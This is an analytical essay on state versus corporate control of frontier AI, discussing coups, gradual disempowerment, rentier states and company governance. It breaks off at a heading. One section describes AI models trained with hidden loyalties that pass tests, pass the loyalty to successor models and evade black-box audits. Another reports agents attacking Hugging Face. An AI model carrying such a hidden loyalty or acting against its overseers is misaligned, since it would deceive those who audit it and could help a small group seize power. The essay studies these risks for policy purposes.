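Some of these proposals would let the US government block a model that a company wants to train or release. Others want the government to take over the companies or build frontier AI itself. In June, Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, warned other executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize", as Fortune (2026) reported. State control has real attractions. But dependence on other people has always limited what rulers can do, whether or not they are elected, and advanced AI could free them from it.

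### The case for a government takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for state control on security grounds in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a startup can't protect its models from all-out foreign espionage, and that a technology this powerful needs a sane chain of command. He predicted that the leading American laboratories would "voluntarily" merge under government leadership and that Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. The merger hasn't happened. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds Aschenbrenner's dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

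A government can vet staff and prosecute leakers, so it might well guard a model better than a company does, but it doesn't have to own the company to do that. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, notes that the armed forces already keep bomber and submarine designs secret while much of the supply chain stays private and open. A takeover also wouldn't fix insecure equipment. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a national project that used existing suppliers could end up with Chinese "trojan horses" in its data centres, and moving production to the United States would take years. Secrets leaked even from the government-run Manhattan Project. It led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), and Soviet spies obtained the design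 of the plutonium bomb.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman bases his case for state control on legitimacy. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (30 October 2026), he writes that a few "oligarchs" shouldn't control a weapon of mass destruction that threatens people's jobs, freedom and lives. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who sees a greater than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. If that estimate is even roughly right, private companies have no right to impose the risk on everyone else. Ackerman also attacks a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model's release above a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. He calls this permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair, since a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal.

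In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman argues that the owners should get nothing and that the Defense Production Act could be used to take the companies. But the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. The Act also gives its powers to the president, so using it would put AI under one official's control, although Ackerman wants the people to control it.

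Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want to free AI from commercial pressure by nationalizing the two companies if investors abandon them. They suspect that the companies may never make lasting profits, because models cost a lot to train, lose value within months and compete with free ones. In their plan, the government would turn the companies' research divisions into national laboratories under Congress and have public utilities run their data centres. The laboratories could then refuse advertising, use only licensed training data and aim for useful tools instead of AGI.

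Schneier and Sanders would also put researchers on civil service pay and let anyone unhappy with it leave. Most federal salaries are capped at around $200,000, a fraction of what leading AI researchers earn, so the laboratories might quickly lose the people who made them worth saving. Public ownership also wouldn't remove every pressure to hurry, since a president racing China can skip precautions just as a company can.

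Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had already rejected nationalisation in June, whether through full ownership or government stakes. He argues that officials would choose winners, companies would compete for political favour, and America would lose the private experimentation that made it the leader. He also fears for free speech. The Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open, and the head of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. A government with similar power over AI companies could press them to change their models' answers. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, gave a similar warning while Trump was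 considering public stakes.

Thierer's examples of political interference are convincing. His argument about innovation is weaker. Public money paid for much of the research behind the early internet, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to be safe may not mind if nationalisation slows it down. He mostly worries that a government would run AI badly, but a government that runs it well could be more dangerous.

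### Why rulers have needed other people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they can't function without them. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a willing army has a reason to extend political rights. This dependence, which Amodei described in autocracies, may constrain governments more than elections do.

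| Whom rulers need | How they restrain an elected government | How they restrain an autocrat | What AI could change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soldiers and police | Refuse illegal orders | Refuse to fire on crowds, or join a coup | Drones and automated surveillance need far fewer people |
| Officials and judges | Apply the law, question orders, alert the press | Delay orders or carry them out half-heartedly | AI drafts, interprets and enforces the rules |
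| Taxpayers | Vote, and expect something for their money | Demand a say when taxes rise | Taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages |

South Korea shows how much reluctance to follow orders can matter in a democracy. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough lawmakers got into the building to vote the decree down within about three hours. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Armed drones instructed to seal the building would have tried to do so without holding back, unless someone had designed them to behave differently.

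### How AI could help someone seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. The group might be the leaders of an AI company, military officers or a head of state who holds office legally. The paper identifies three things that would make a coup easier.

The first danger is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. If a government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems, someone has to decide whose orders the systems follow when orders conflict. A president might insist that they follow the commander-in-chief, but then they could help a president who loses an election and refuses to leave.

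Someone with access to training could also give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it behaves normally in every test but serves one person's interests when it matters. That model could later help train its successors and pass the loyalty on to them. The government might then unknowingly deploy models with this loyalty throughout the army.

The last is exclusive access to the best AI. A few people with a model far ahead of everyone else's could use it to plan strategy, find weaknesses in military networks or design weapons. If AI can do the work of thousands of experts, the plotters don't have to recruit human ones.

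Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of refusing in a way that exposes the plot. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. With ten people, the chance is 0.99^10, or about 90%. Real plotters choose people they trust, and refusals aren't independent because soldiers watch what others do, but a plot is still much easier to keep secret if it needs only a few people.

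In an authoritarian state, the ruler already has the power that a coup would bring, so AI would mainly make him harder to remove. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and insiders overthrew about two-thirds of them. A ruler with an obedient AI army would have less to fear from his generals. He would instead depend on the engineers who train and maintain it, and one of them might have secretly trained it to obey someone other than the ruler.

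These dangers depend on AI much more capable than today's and on machines for it to control. An army still needs people to repair its drones and load its weapons. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that she wouldn't be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at the level it had reached by then. AI has improved a great deal since, but the armed forces of democracies still consist mostly of people.

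A nationalised project could combine all three risk factors. It would have one chain of command, strong reasons for secrecy and, if it succeeded, the best AI in the country. Davidson and his colleagues therefore advise against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

### Losing influence without a coup

Citizens could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a government that adopts AI one task at a time, because AI officials work faster, cost less and don't take bribes, and because a country that refuses to use them may fall behind its rivals. Crime goes down and public services improve. Politicians begin to ask AI which laws to pass, then let it write them, until the law is too complicated for anyone to follow without AI. An oversight board still exists, but it needs another AI to check the first one.

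In this account, people would still vote, but their votes would have less and less influence. Politicians could eventually lose control too, if they approved decisions they couldn't check. That makes gradual disempowerment different from a coup, in which at least one person gains power.

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that states and companies invest in ordinary people because they profit from it. Educated workers earn more, so they pay more tax. If AI does the work, a government can fund itself with taxes from AI companies and has no economic reason to fund schools or help the unemployed. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether that figure rises towards the share that some states get from oil, from about 30% in Norway to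 75% in Saudi Arabia.

This is too pessimistic about democracies that still work. Most pensioners don't have jobs, yet pensions are among the largest items in the budgets of rich democracies, partly because pensioners vote. People who lost their jobs to AI could vote for an income in the same way. Drago and Laine reply that a state paying such an income could fall behind competitors that didn't. But if AI made a country five times as rich, paying every citizen as much as the average person produces today would take a fifth of its output. That would be a disadvantage against a rival that paid nothing, but hardly a crippling one. In an autocracy nobody could vote for the payments, so they would depend on the ruler's generosity or his fear of revolt.

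The bigger worry for democracies is that voting might stop giving people control over the government. Hadshar doesn't expect the United States to abolish elections, but she describes a future in which parties use biased AI to choose their candidates, nobody has a job, and the candidate who promises the best handouts wins. A small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe, and voters go along with it because they are getting richer. She thinks several changes would reinforce one another. People without jobs can't strike, and people who rely on AI to understand events may not notice who is gaining power.

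Hadshar's scenario is a possibility, and she doesn't estimate how likely it is. Almost everyone outside the small group would lose from it, including many of today's rich and powerful, so they would have strong reasons to resist. She accepts this as the best objection, but answers that events might move too fast for institutions to respond, and that wars or unemployment could distract people.

### What oil states show

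Some governments already don't depend much on taxpayers. Political scientists call them rentier states, because they live on income, or "rent", from a resource such as oil. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews how this affects politics. Among countries that were authoritarian in 1960, or at independence if that came later, none with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic by 2008.

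A field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia supports the proposed mechanism. Villagers in a "taxation" group watched their officials more closely, while those in a "windfall" group did not. People seem to care more about how officials spend money when it came from them.

The history of oil suggests that an authoritarian government that takes over its AI industry could become harder to remove, even if it gains no new weapons. Ross found that from 1960 to 1979, dictatorships with oil were as likely to become democracies as those without it. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. By then, most oil-rich developing countries had nationalised their petroleum industries, which gave their rulers money that had previously gone to foreign companies. A study of five former Soviet republics similarly found that oil weakened state institutions only where the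 government dominated the industry. Some researchers doubt that oil causes these patterns, since short-term changes in oil income don't predict changes in democracy. Ross replies that a ruler may need several years of high income to build a lasting system for buying support.

The evidence on how oil affects democracies is mixed. Some studies find that it makes them more stable, some find no effect, and others find that the effect depends on a country's wealth and institutions. Norway is the best-known success. Its state oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen, and the state owns most of the country's largest oil company. Norway is also one of the world's healthiest democracies. But it had been a stable democracy with little corruption for decades before it found oil, so it is a better model for Germany or Canada than for a country with weak courts. Norway's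 government also still depends on its citizens' work and taxes, which might not be true of a government that got its revenue from AI.

Guyana is a less reassuring case. ExxonMobil found huge oil deposits there in 2015. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* reports that, before production had fully begun, the ruling party delayed elections, clearly lost them, and then refused to give up power for five months. The party eventually left office, but the prospect of oil money had given it more to lose.

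Autocracies with similar incomes can treat their people very differently. *The Intelligence Curse* compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and they had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the oil money. Drago and Laine cite research that attributes Oman's welfare spending partly to its ruler's fear of revolt. AI surveillance could remove that fear, and with it a ruler's motive for sharing the country's wealth.

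A state that controls AI may be more dangerous than an oil state, because oil states still need soldiers, police and officials, and AI could replace all three. But oil stays in the ground whatever the population does, while AI depends on chips from abroad, constant repairs and business customers. As long as a government needs people for these things, those people have some bargaining power.

### How much would a legislature know?

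In a democracy, the legislature is supposed to control what the government does with its money and weapons. The Manhattan Project shows how easily secrecy can weaken that control. Late in 1942 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, wrote to President Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional committee "would be ruinous to the essential secrecy". Wellerstein (2011) quotes the letter in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* and adds that Bush doubted a committee would believe in an atomic bomb. Bush estimated that the project would cost $400 million, but it ended up costing about $2 billion.

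By 1944 the Manhattan Project needed its own money from Congress. Officials told seven or eight legislators about the project, and these legislators hid $800 million for it in a military spending bill under the phrase "expediting production", as the reporter Catie Edmondson explains in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. At most 1.5% of the 531 members of Congress therefore knew they were approving two-fifths of the cost of the atomic bomb. Edmondson found no sign in the records of the debate that anyone had questioned the phrase.

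Two members of Congress did become suspicious of the project's spending. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste, asked about it, and the secretary of war told him to trust the government. He got a full account only after he became president in April 1945. Albert Engel, a congressman who paid for his own inspections of military sites, couldn't get into the project's huge plant at Oak Ridge until 1945.

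More information reached Congress unofficially. Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, wrote that officials had described the project to a House subcommittee only "in a general way", but members of Congress had heard a good deal about it from their constituents. With more than 120,000 people working on the bomb, some were bound to talk. A project that used AI for most of its work would employ far fewer people who could talk about it.

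According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, secrecy let the project's managers make decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations". Secrecy made the project faster and its managers less accountable, and a government that saw itself in an AI race would also be tempted to work in secret.

A frontier AI project would be harder to hide. The $800 million was about 1% of American military spending in 1944, while the $650 billion that the hyperscalers planned to invest this year is around two-thirds of the current defence budget. Congress has also had intelligence committees since the 1970s. But even if Congress approved all the spending on a data centre, a government could still keep secret how it trains its models, what it uses them for and whose orders they will follow.

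### What could stop a ruler from misusing AI?

Davidson and his colleagues recommend that governments buy AI from several developers, so that no single person or company shapes every system in the army. Models from different companies could also check one another. But all the companies answer to the same government, which can punish those that refuse a task and turn to a more willing rival, as the dispute over Claude showed. An authoritarian government can pressure its developers with even less resistance.

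Auditors could examine models for hidden loyalties before anyone deploys them, but current methods aren't reliable enough. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that audits from outside a model can miss a narrow secret loyalty. Auditors who work for the president may also overlook a loyalty to the president, and a dictator would order audits to make sure every model was loyal to him.

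Hadshar points out that a well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to switch off its AI if the government tried to use it to seize power, and that an audit would remove this defence. But nobody should rely on such a switch, because a company could just as easily use it against a legitimate government. It would be safer for a company to state its limits openly in the contract and have a court enforce them.

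Developers could instead train AI to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers in many countries must. This would restore some of the protection that is lost when machines replace people. But the model would have to distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones when the law is most in dispute. Yoon's decree looked like an official act, and the Constitutional Court took four months to remove him from office for it. A model that refused too readily could leave an army unable to respond to an invasion, and one that decided for itself when to disobey an elected government would bring back the risk of losing control of AI.

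A short list of forbidden acts would avoid much of this difficulty. AI could refuse to stop a legislature from meeting, arrest judges or cancel an election, and report any such order to a court. But a government with a copy of the model's weights could retrain it to obey, so outside inspectors would need to be able to check which version the army was using. In a country where the ruler makes the law, AI that followed the law would still obey the ruler.

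Hadshar also wants courts, legislatures and investigative journalists to have frontier AI, so that the executive isn't the only institution that can keep up with events. This would cost less than most of the alternatives, and it would help against gradual disempowerment as well as coups. A congressional committee with good AI could read every line of a spending bill and ask about vague items like "expediting production", but the executive could still refuse to answer, as the War Department did when Truman asked about that one. Legislators would also need a legal right to see how the government trains and uses its models, and a majority willing to use that right against a president of its own party.

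## Is control by a few companies any safer?

AI companies have no army, no police and no power to tax, so leaving frontier AI with them seems to avoid the worst dangers of state control. But this protection depends partly on how many companies there are. If a single company had AI far better than everyone else's, few outsiders could spot its mistakes, customers would have no comparable alternative, and the government might not be able to do without it.

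### What pushes AI towards oligopoly

High fixed costs push AI towards oligopoly, a market in which a few firms make most of the sales. A developer has to pay for training before it sells anything, and training costs the same however many customers the model attracts. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing revealed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. That is about 12 times the $65 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was on course for in August, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). Some of this compute will serve customers, but the company has to commit the money before it knows how many customers it will have.

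Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), give a rough test for how many developers a market can support. If revenue is more than double the cost of training, two developers can split it and both cover their costs. Suppose customers pay $65 billion a year beyond the cost of serving them, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $20 billion. Three equal companies would each take in about $22 billion and survive, but four would take in about $16 billion each and lose money. If the cost then tripled while revenue only doubled, only two could cover their costs. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that economies of scale lead to fewer developers, but not necessarily to one.

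Chips are scarce as well as expensive, and newcomers mostly have to rent them from large cloud companies that have already invested in rival laboratories. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic. These ties give a laboratory compute it couldn't otherwise afford, but they also leave fewer companies making fully independent decisions.

A company can also use its strongest model to speed up its own research while keeping the model unreleased so that rivals can't distill it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

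### What keeps the market open

The price of a given level of quality falls quickly, users can easily switch, and the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. A company that overcharged for a model of last year's quality would soon lose customers to one they can download for free.

Anthropic's finances suggest that reaching the frontier used to be fairly cheap. Mowshowitz reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The $80 billion loss in its accounts came from revaluing notes as its share price rose. But a company starting today would have to compete with Anthropic when it has $800 billion of commitments.

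OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. These figures can't be converted into market shares, because a weekly count is stricter than a monthly one and many people use both products. Kahl estimates that American companies have about 70% of the world's AI compute but doesn't break that down by company, though the hyperscalers' $650 billion of planned investment suggests that four companies own most of it. Ordinary users can still choose between products, but they have no choice over the models that companies keep for themselves.

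### Could one company outgrow the world?

In an appendix to his Forethought essay on whether a country could outgrow the world, Davidson asks whether a company could do the same. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's compute, by lobbying for favourable rules, or even by sabotaging its rivals.

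The company would then control nearly all of the world's mental work, but it would also need factories and machines. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. The company would have to build machines that build more machines, and do so before a rival caught up. If it started with $1 trillion of capital and had nine months, the capital would have to double every month:

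$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

Davidson expects physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI arrives. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to $1.7 trillion in nine months, which is less than 0.5% of the world's stock. Matching the rest of the world would take almost nine years, even if everyone else built nothing. He later added that faster doubling is more plausible if AI has first improved its own software very rapidly. He still considers the outcome unlikely, though "surprisingly plausible".

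A company has one advantage over a country: it can stop its own divisions from selling technology to outsiders, whereas a government would have to stop thousands of competing businesses. But a government can seize a company's factories and would have strong security reasons to do so. The company would need enough political influence to prevent this while it was still building.

### How market power becomes political power

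Companies can gain too much influence without owning half the world's capital. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that the economic power of those who control AGI could undermine democratic institutions. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the breakdown of those institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but extremely bad outcome.

Lobbying is the most familiar route. In 2025, investors and executives including OpenAI's Greg Brockman backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI rules. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Companies that fund opposite sides partly offset each other's influence, but they can still agree on rules that keep newcomers out. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) makes much the same charge against Amodei as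 Sacks did. If every developer had to take a $10 million test, it would cost Anthropic less than 0.02% of its revenue, but a company with $100 million in revenue would have to spend 10%.

A state can also come to depend on its supplier. If a government ran its tax office and intelligence analysis on one company's model, replacing it could take months, and the company could use that time to bargain over prices or laws. The dispute over Claude suggests that a company's bargaining power depends on whether the government has a substitute. The Pentagon quickly turned to OpenAI, but other agencies reportedly still wanted Anthropic's Mythos model.

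Control of information may be the hardest route to detect. A company could slightly change how its model describes a candidate or a law that affects its business. Every reader of a newspaper can see the same slanted article, but each user of a model gets a private answer. Small effects could matter, since Joe Biden's win in 2020 depended on about 43,000 votes across three states. Researchers can look for bias by asking a model the same questions many times, though they can't easily test what it tells a particular user.

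More openness would help. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) points to Community Notes on the social network X. Users write corrections to posts, and the system favours those that people from different political sides find useful. X publishes the algorithm, so outsiders can check how it works. An AI company could likewise publish the instructions it gives its model, though the model's training would be much harder for outsiders to inspect.

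### What the companies' own checks can do

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Delaware law requires their directors to balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders and of other people the company affects. Directors can therefore give up profit for safety, but the law rarely forces them to. A decision is lawful if the directors are well informed, have no conflict of interest and choose something a sensible person might choose. Only shareholders, not people harmed by the company's AI, can sue over this balance, and at a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts have rarely had to apply the balancing requirement.

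Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company and can appoint most of its directors. The directors can dismiss the chief executive, and TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO* reports that Amodei has confirmed this. But *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company went public on 19 November. Mowshowitz says the founders also have a special class of share and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The trust will run the company only after enough founders have left.

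Anthropic's trust has appointed directors, including Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, but it has never publicly fought the founders. OpenAI's experience suggests how such a fight might go. On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees, many of whom were about to sell valuable shares, threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Anthropic's employees also own shares, so the people who could decide a dispute between the founders and the trust would have money at stake.

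In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about 26% of it. A special Class N share lets the Foundation control the company's board even if it sells that stake (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, a safety committee at the Foundation can halt the release of a model, and directors must ignore shareholders' profits when deciding safety questions. On paper, this is a stronger check than Anthropic's trust, because the founders can't overrule it.

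But the Foundation could also lose a lot of money by halting a release. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, and made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If halting a release cut OpenAI's share price by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on its $140 billion of shares, more than 300 times what it gave away that year.

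When the new structure began, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company, so most of them would have been checking their own decisions. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that the heads of two banks, Nubank and BNY, joined OpenAI's boards in July as it considered a stock market listing in 2027. The safety committee has not yet publicly overruled management. Lawsuits haven't been much of a check either. Grinstein (2026) reports in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* that Elon Musk, an early funder, lost a lawsuit claiming that Altman had abandoned OpenAI's original mission.

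### Amodei's case for joint control

The people who run these companies say they shouldn't have so much power. When OpenAI filed for its listing in June, Altman wrote that AI should be widely distributed rather than controlled by a few companies or governments (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). In November 2025, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making decisions about AI (Rogelberg, 2026).

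Amodei went further in a television interview on 13 September 2026. He said it had "always been very strange" that a private company was building this technology, and he said the government and the public needed a stake in it (Rupar, 2026). He seems to have meant a say in decisions more than shares, because he went on to mention Anthropic's support for regulation. But Bolt (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* that he didn't want the government to take sole control and suggested joint governance instead.

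Amodei wants evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors have at some banks. Under his September plan, companies in democracies would also agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need the government's help because some of these agreements would be legally difficult.

In his November essay, Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. When one of Anthropic's practices persuades someone to join, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This probably works for measures that attract talented staff, but it is less likely to work for an expensive delay that would benefit only outsiders.

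The columnist Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the commercial race he wants to slow. Anthropic has since accepted outside evaluators, but Mowshowitz reads its filing to mean that it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. That may be reasonable for a company with close competitors. But until a government acts, this position leaves the largest decisions to company leaders who say they shouldn't be making them.

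### One project or several?

If competition makes companies careless, democracies could merge their AGI efforts into a single project. Hadshar and Davidson compare this with having several projects and find its effect on racing unclear. Western companies would no longer race against each other, but they would also lose the incentive to find faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research to look responsible. Pooling their chips could give the United States a longer lead over China and more time to pause. But China might pool its own efforts in response, and it would be politically hard to stop a project that existed to beat China.

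A single project could also make security better or worse. It would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but spies would try harder to break in. It would probably stop less capable thieves, but it might not stop China.

A merger would concentrate power. No rival would have the expertise to expose the project's wrongdoing, and the project could keep its best models to itself without losing customers. It would also be closer to the government, because a president could give one project all of the limited time available for dealing with AI companies. Hadshar and Davidson think this would make a coup easier. They tentatively conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good, though they consider the question very uncertain.

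They also put the risk of catastrophe from AI that people can't control at under 10%, and someone more worried about it could reasonably disagree with them. Several projects aren't automatically safer than one. If each of five projects independently had a 5% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. A single project would then be safer unless its own risk was above 23%. In practice the risks aren't independent, since the companies use similar methods, and a lone project might become less careful without outsiders to criticise it.

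Hadshar and Davidson think the design of AI projects matters more than how many there are. A single project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then let many companies adapt and sell the models. If there were several projects, they could be required to get a central body's approval before training much more capable models. The leader could also be required to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. But a powerful single project could more easily abandon such rules, because it would have no competitors ready to take its customers.

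### How states and companies compare

Bullock and colleagues use Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor" in which people are free, where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to restrain the state. AGI could lead to a "despotic Leviathan", a state that watches and controls everyone, or an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern people and organisations with powerful AI.

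Both dangers depend on what a government can see. In 2022, an American regulator had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this, and police mostly ignore it, but the software made every case visible. A state with AGI could similarly spot and punish every minor offence. A company with better AI than its regulator could hide its activities in arrangements too complicated for officials to follow.

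| | Control by a democratic state | Control by a few companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawful force | Can arrest people and wage war | Rely on the state's courts and police |
| Removal | Voters can replace the government | Directors or shareholders can replace managers, unless the founders can block them |
| Ability to leave | Citizens have to emigrate | Customers can switch |
| Secrecy | Can classify information and jail leakers | Protect trade secrets, but publish accounts if listed |
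| Pressure to cut safety | Rival states and the next election | Rival companies and investors |
| Error correction | Courts, press and elections, but a mistake can affect everyone | Several companies can try different methods, but others bear much of the harm |

The biggest difference is that only governments can lawfully use force, which makes control by companies safer in this respect. A company can cancel someone's account but can't legally imprison them. This advantage would shrink if AI let a company carry out cyberattacks that the government couldn't stop or trace.

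The public can remove the leaders of a democratic state more easily than those of an AI company. Voters can replace a president after four years, but people who buy Anthropic's shares can't outvote its founders, and people who only use Claude have no vote at all. An autocratic state doesn't have this advantage. Even in a democracy, elections are slow compared with AI progress. At the current rate measured by METR, the length of tasks that AI can do would double about 13 times in one presidential term.

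Customers can easily leave a company whose product is bad, but this does much less to protect people from a dangerous product, because many of the people a company's AI affects aren't its customers. Someone whose bank uses AI to refuse them a loan didn't choose the model, and nobody can opt out of an AI-driven attack on the power grid.

Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation on safety, but resigned a few months later. He had concluded that no company could build this technology safely, because of competition and the race with China, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said in a September PBS interview on the television station TPT. Coxon could explain this to a journalist, whereas a scientist on a classified project might go to prison for describing its dangers in detail. Government control would end the commercial competition but not the race with China.

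Companies can learn from small failures, including each other's. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and tightened its security. Amodei urged OpenAI's competitors to act as if the incident had happened to them. But Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's safeguards. Companies can also learn from a mistake only if people survive it and still control the AI.

Control by a few companies is safer mainly because it lowers the risk of oppression by force. It offers little extra protection against an AI disaster, and it gives the public less power to remove the people in charge.

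### When the state and the companies stop checking each other

Separate institutions can restrain each other. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance, the government temporarily restricted Fable 5, and courts heard the dispute over the Pentagon's blacklist. The government and the company could oppose each other partly because each could manage without the other. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, which is about 0.15% of the company's expected revenue per year. Lockheed Martin, an arms manufacturer that makes about three quarters of its sales to the US government, could hardly afford a similar refusal. AI companies will find it harder to refuse the military's demands if they come to depend on its contracts.

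A partnership could suit both sides. The government would get surveillance tools and favourable answers from chatbots, and the company would get contracts, lenient regulation and protection from competitors. The public learned many details of the Claude dispute because Anthropic sued, but a company that benefited from the arrangement would have no reason to sue. Fortune (2026) reported that the investor Gavin Baker accused Anthropic of wanting something similar, in which only the company and the US government would decide who could use the most powerful AI. His evidence was second-hand, and Amodei responded with a long defence of Anthropic's approach, but such an arrangement would be dangerous whoever proposed it.

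Britain's East India Company, an extreme historical example, ruled much of India under a charter from Parliament and had an army of about 260,000 by the early 1800s. Many members of Parliament owned its shares, and when the company ran short of money in 1773, Parliament gave it a loan and added some supervision. Indians could not vote out the company or the Parliament that protected it. The British state took over the company's territories only in 1858, after a huge rebellion.

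Governments can make this less likely by using several suppliers, publishing contracts where security allows, and barring officials who regulate AI companies from owning shares in them. Outside evaluators would also help, as long as neither the company nor the president could dismiss them for reporting bad news.

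## Could countries and the public share ownership?

Frontier AI doesn't have to belong to one government or a few companies. Investors around the world could buy shares in the companies, several governments could build AI together, or citizens could own a stake through a public fund. Four tests help to separate the realistic plans from the merely attractive ones:

1. Does something like it exist, or has it worked before?
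2. Who would have to consent, and what would they give up?
3. How long would it take to set up?
4. Would it survive once the stakes rose?

The last test is the hardest to pass. A government can easily promise to share the profits of AGI while there are none. If those profits ever exceeded the value of everything else the country produced, its leaders would have a very strong reason to break the promise.

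### Open Global Investment

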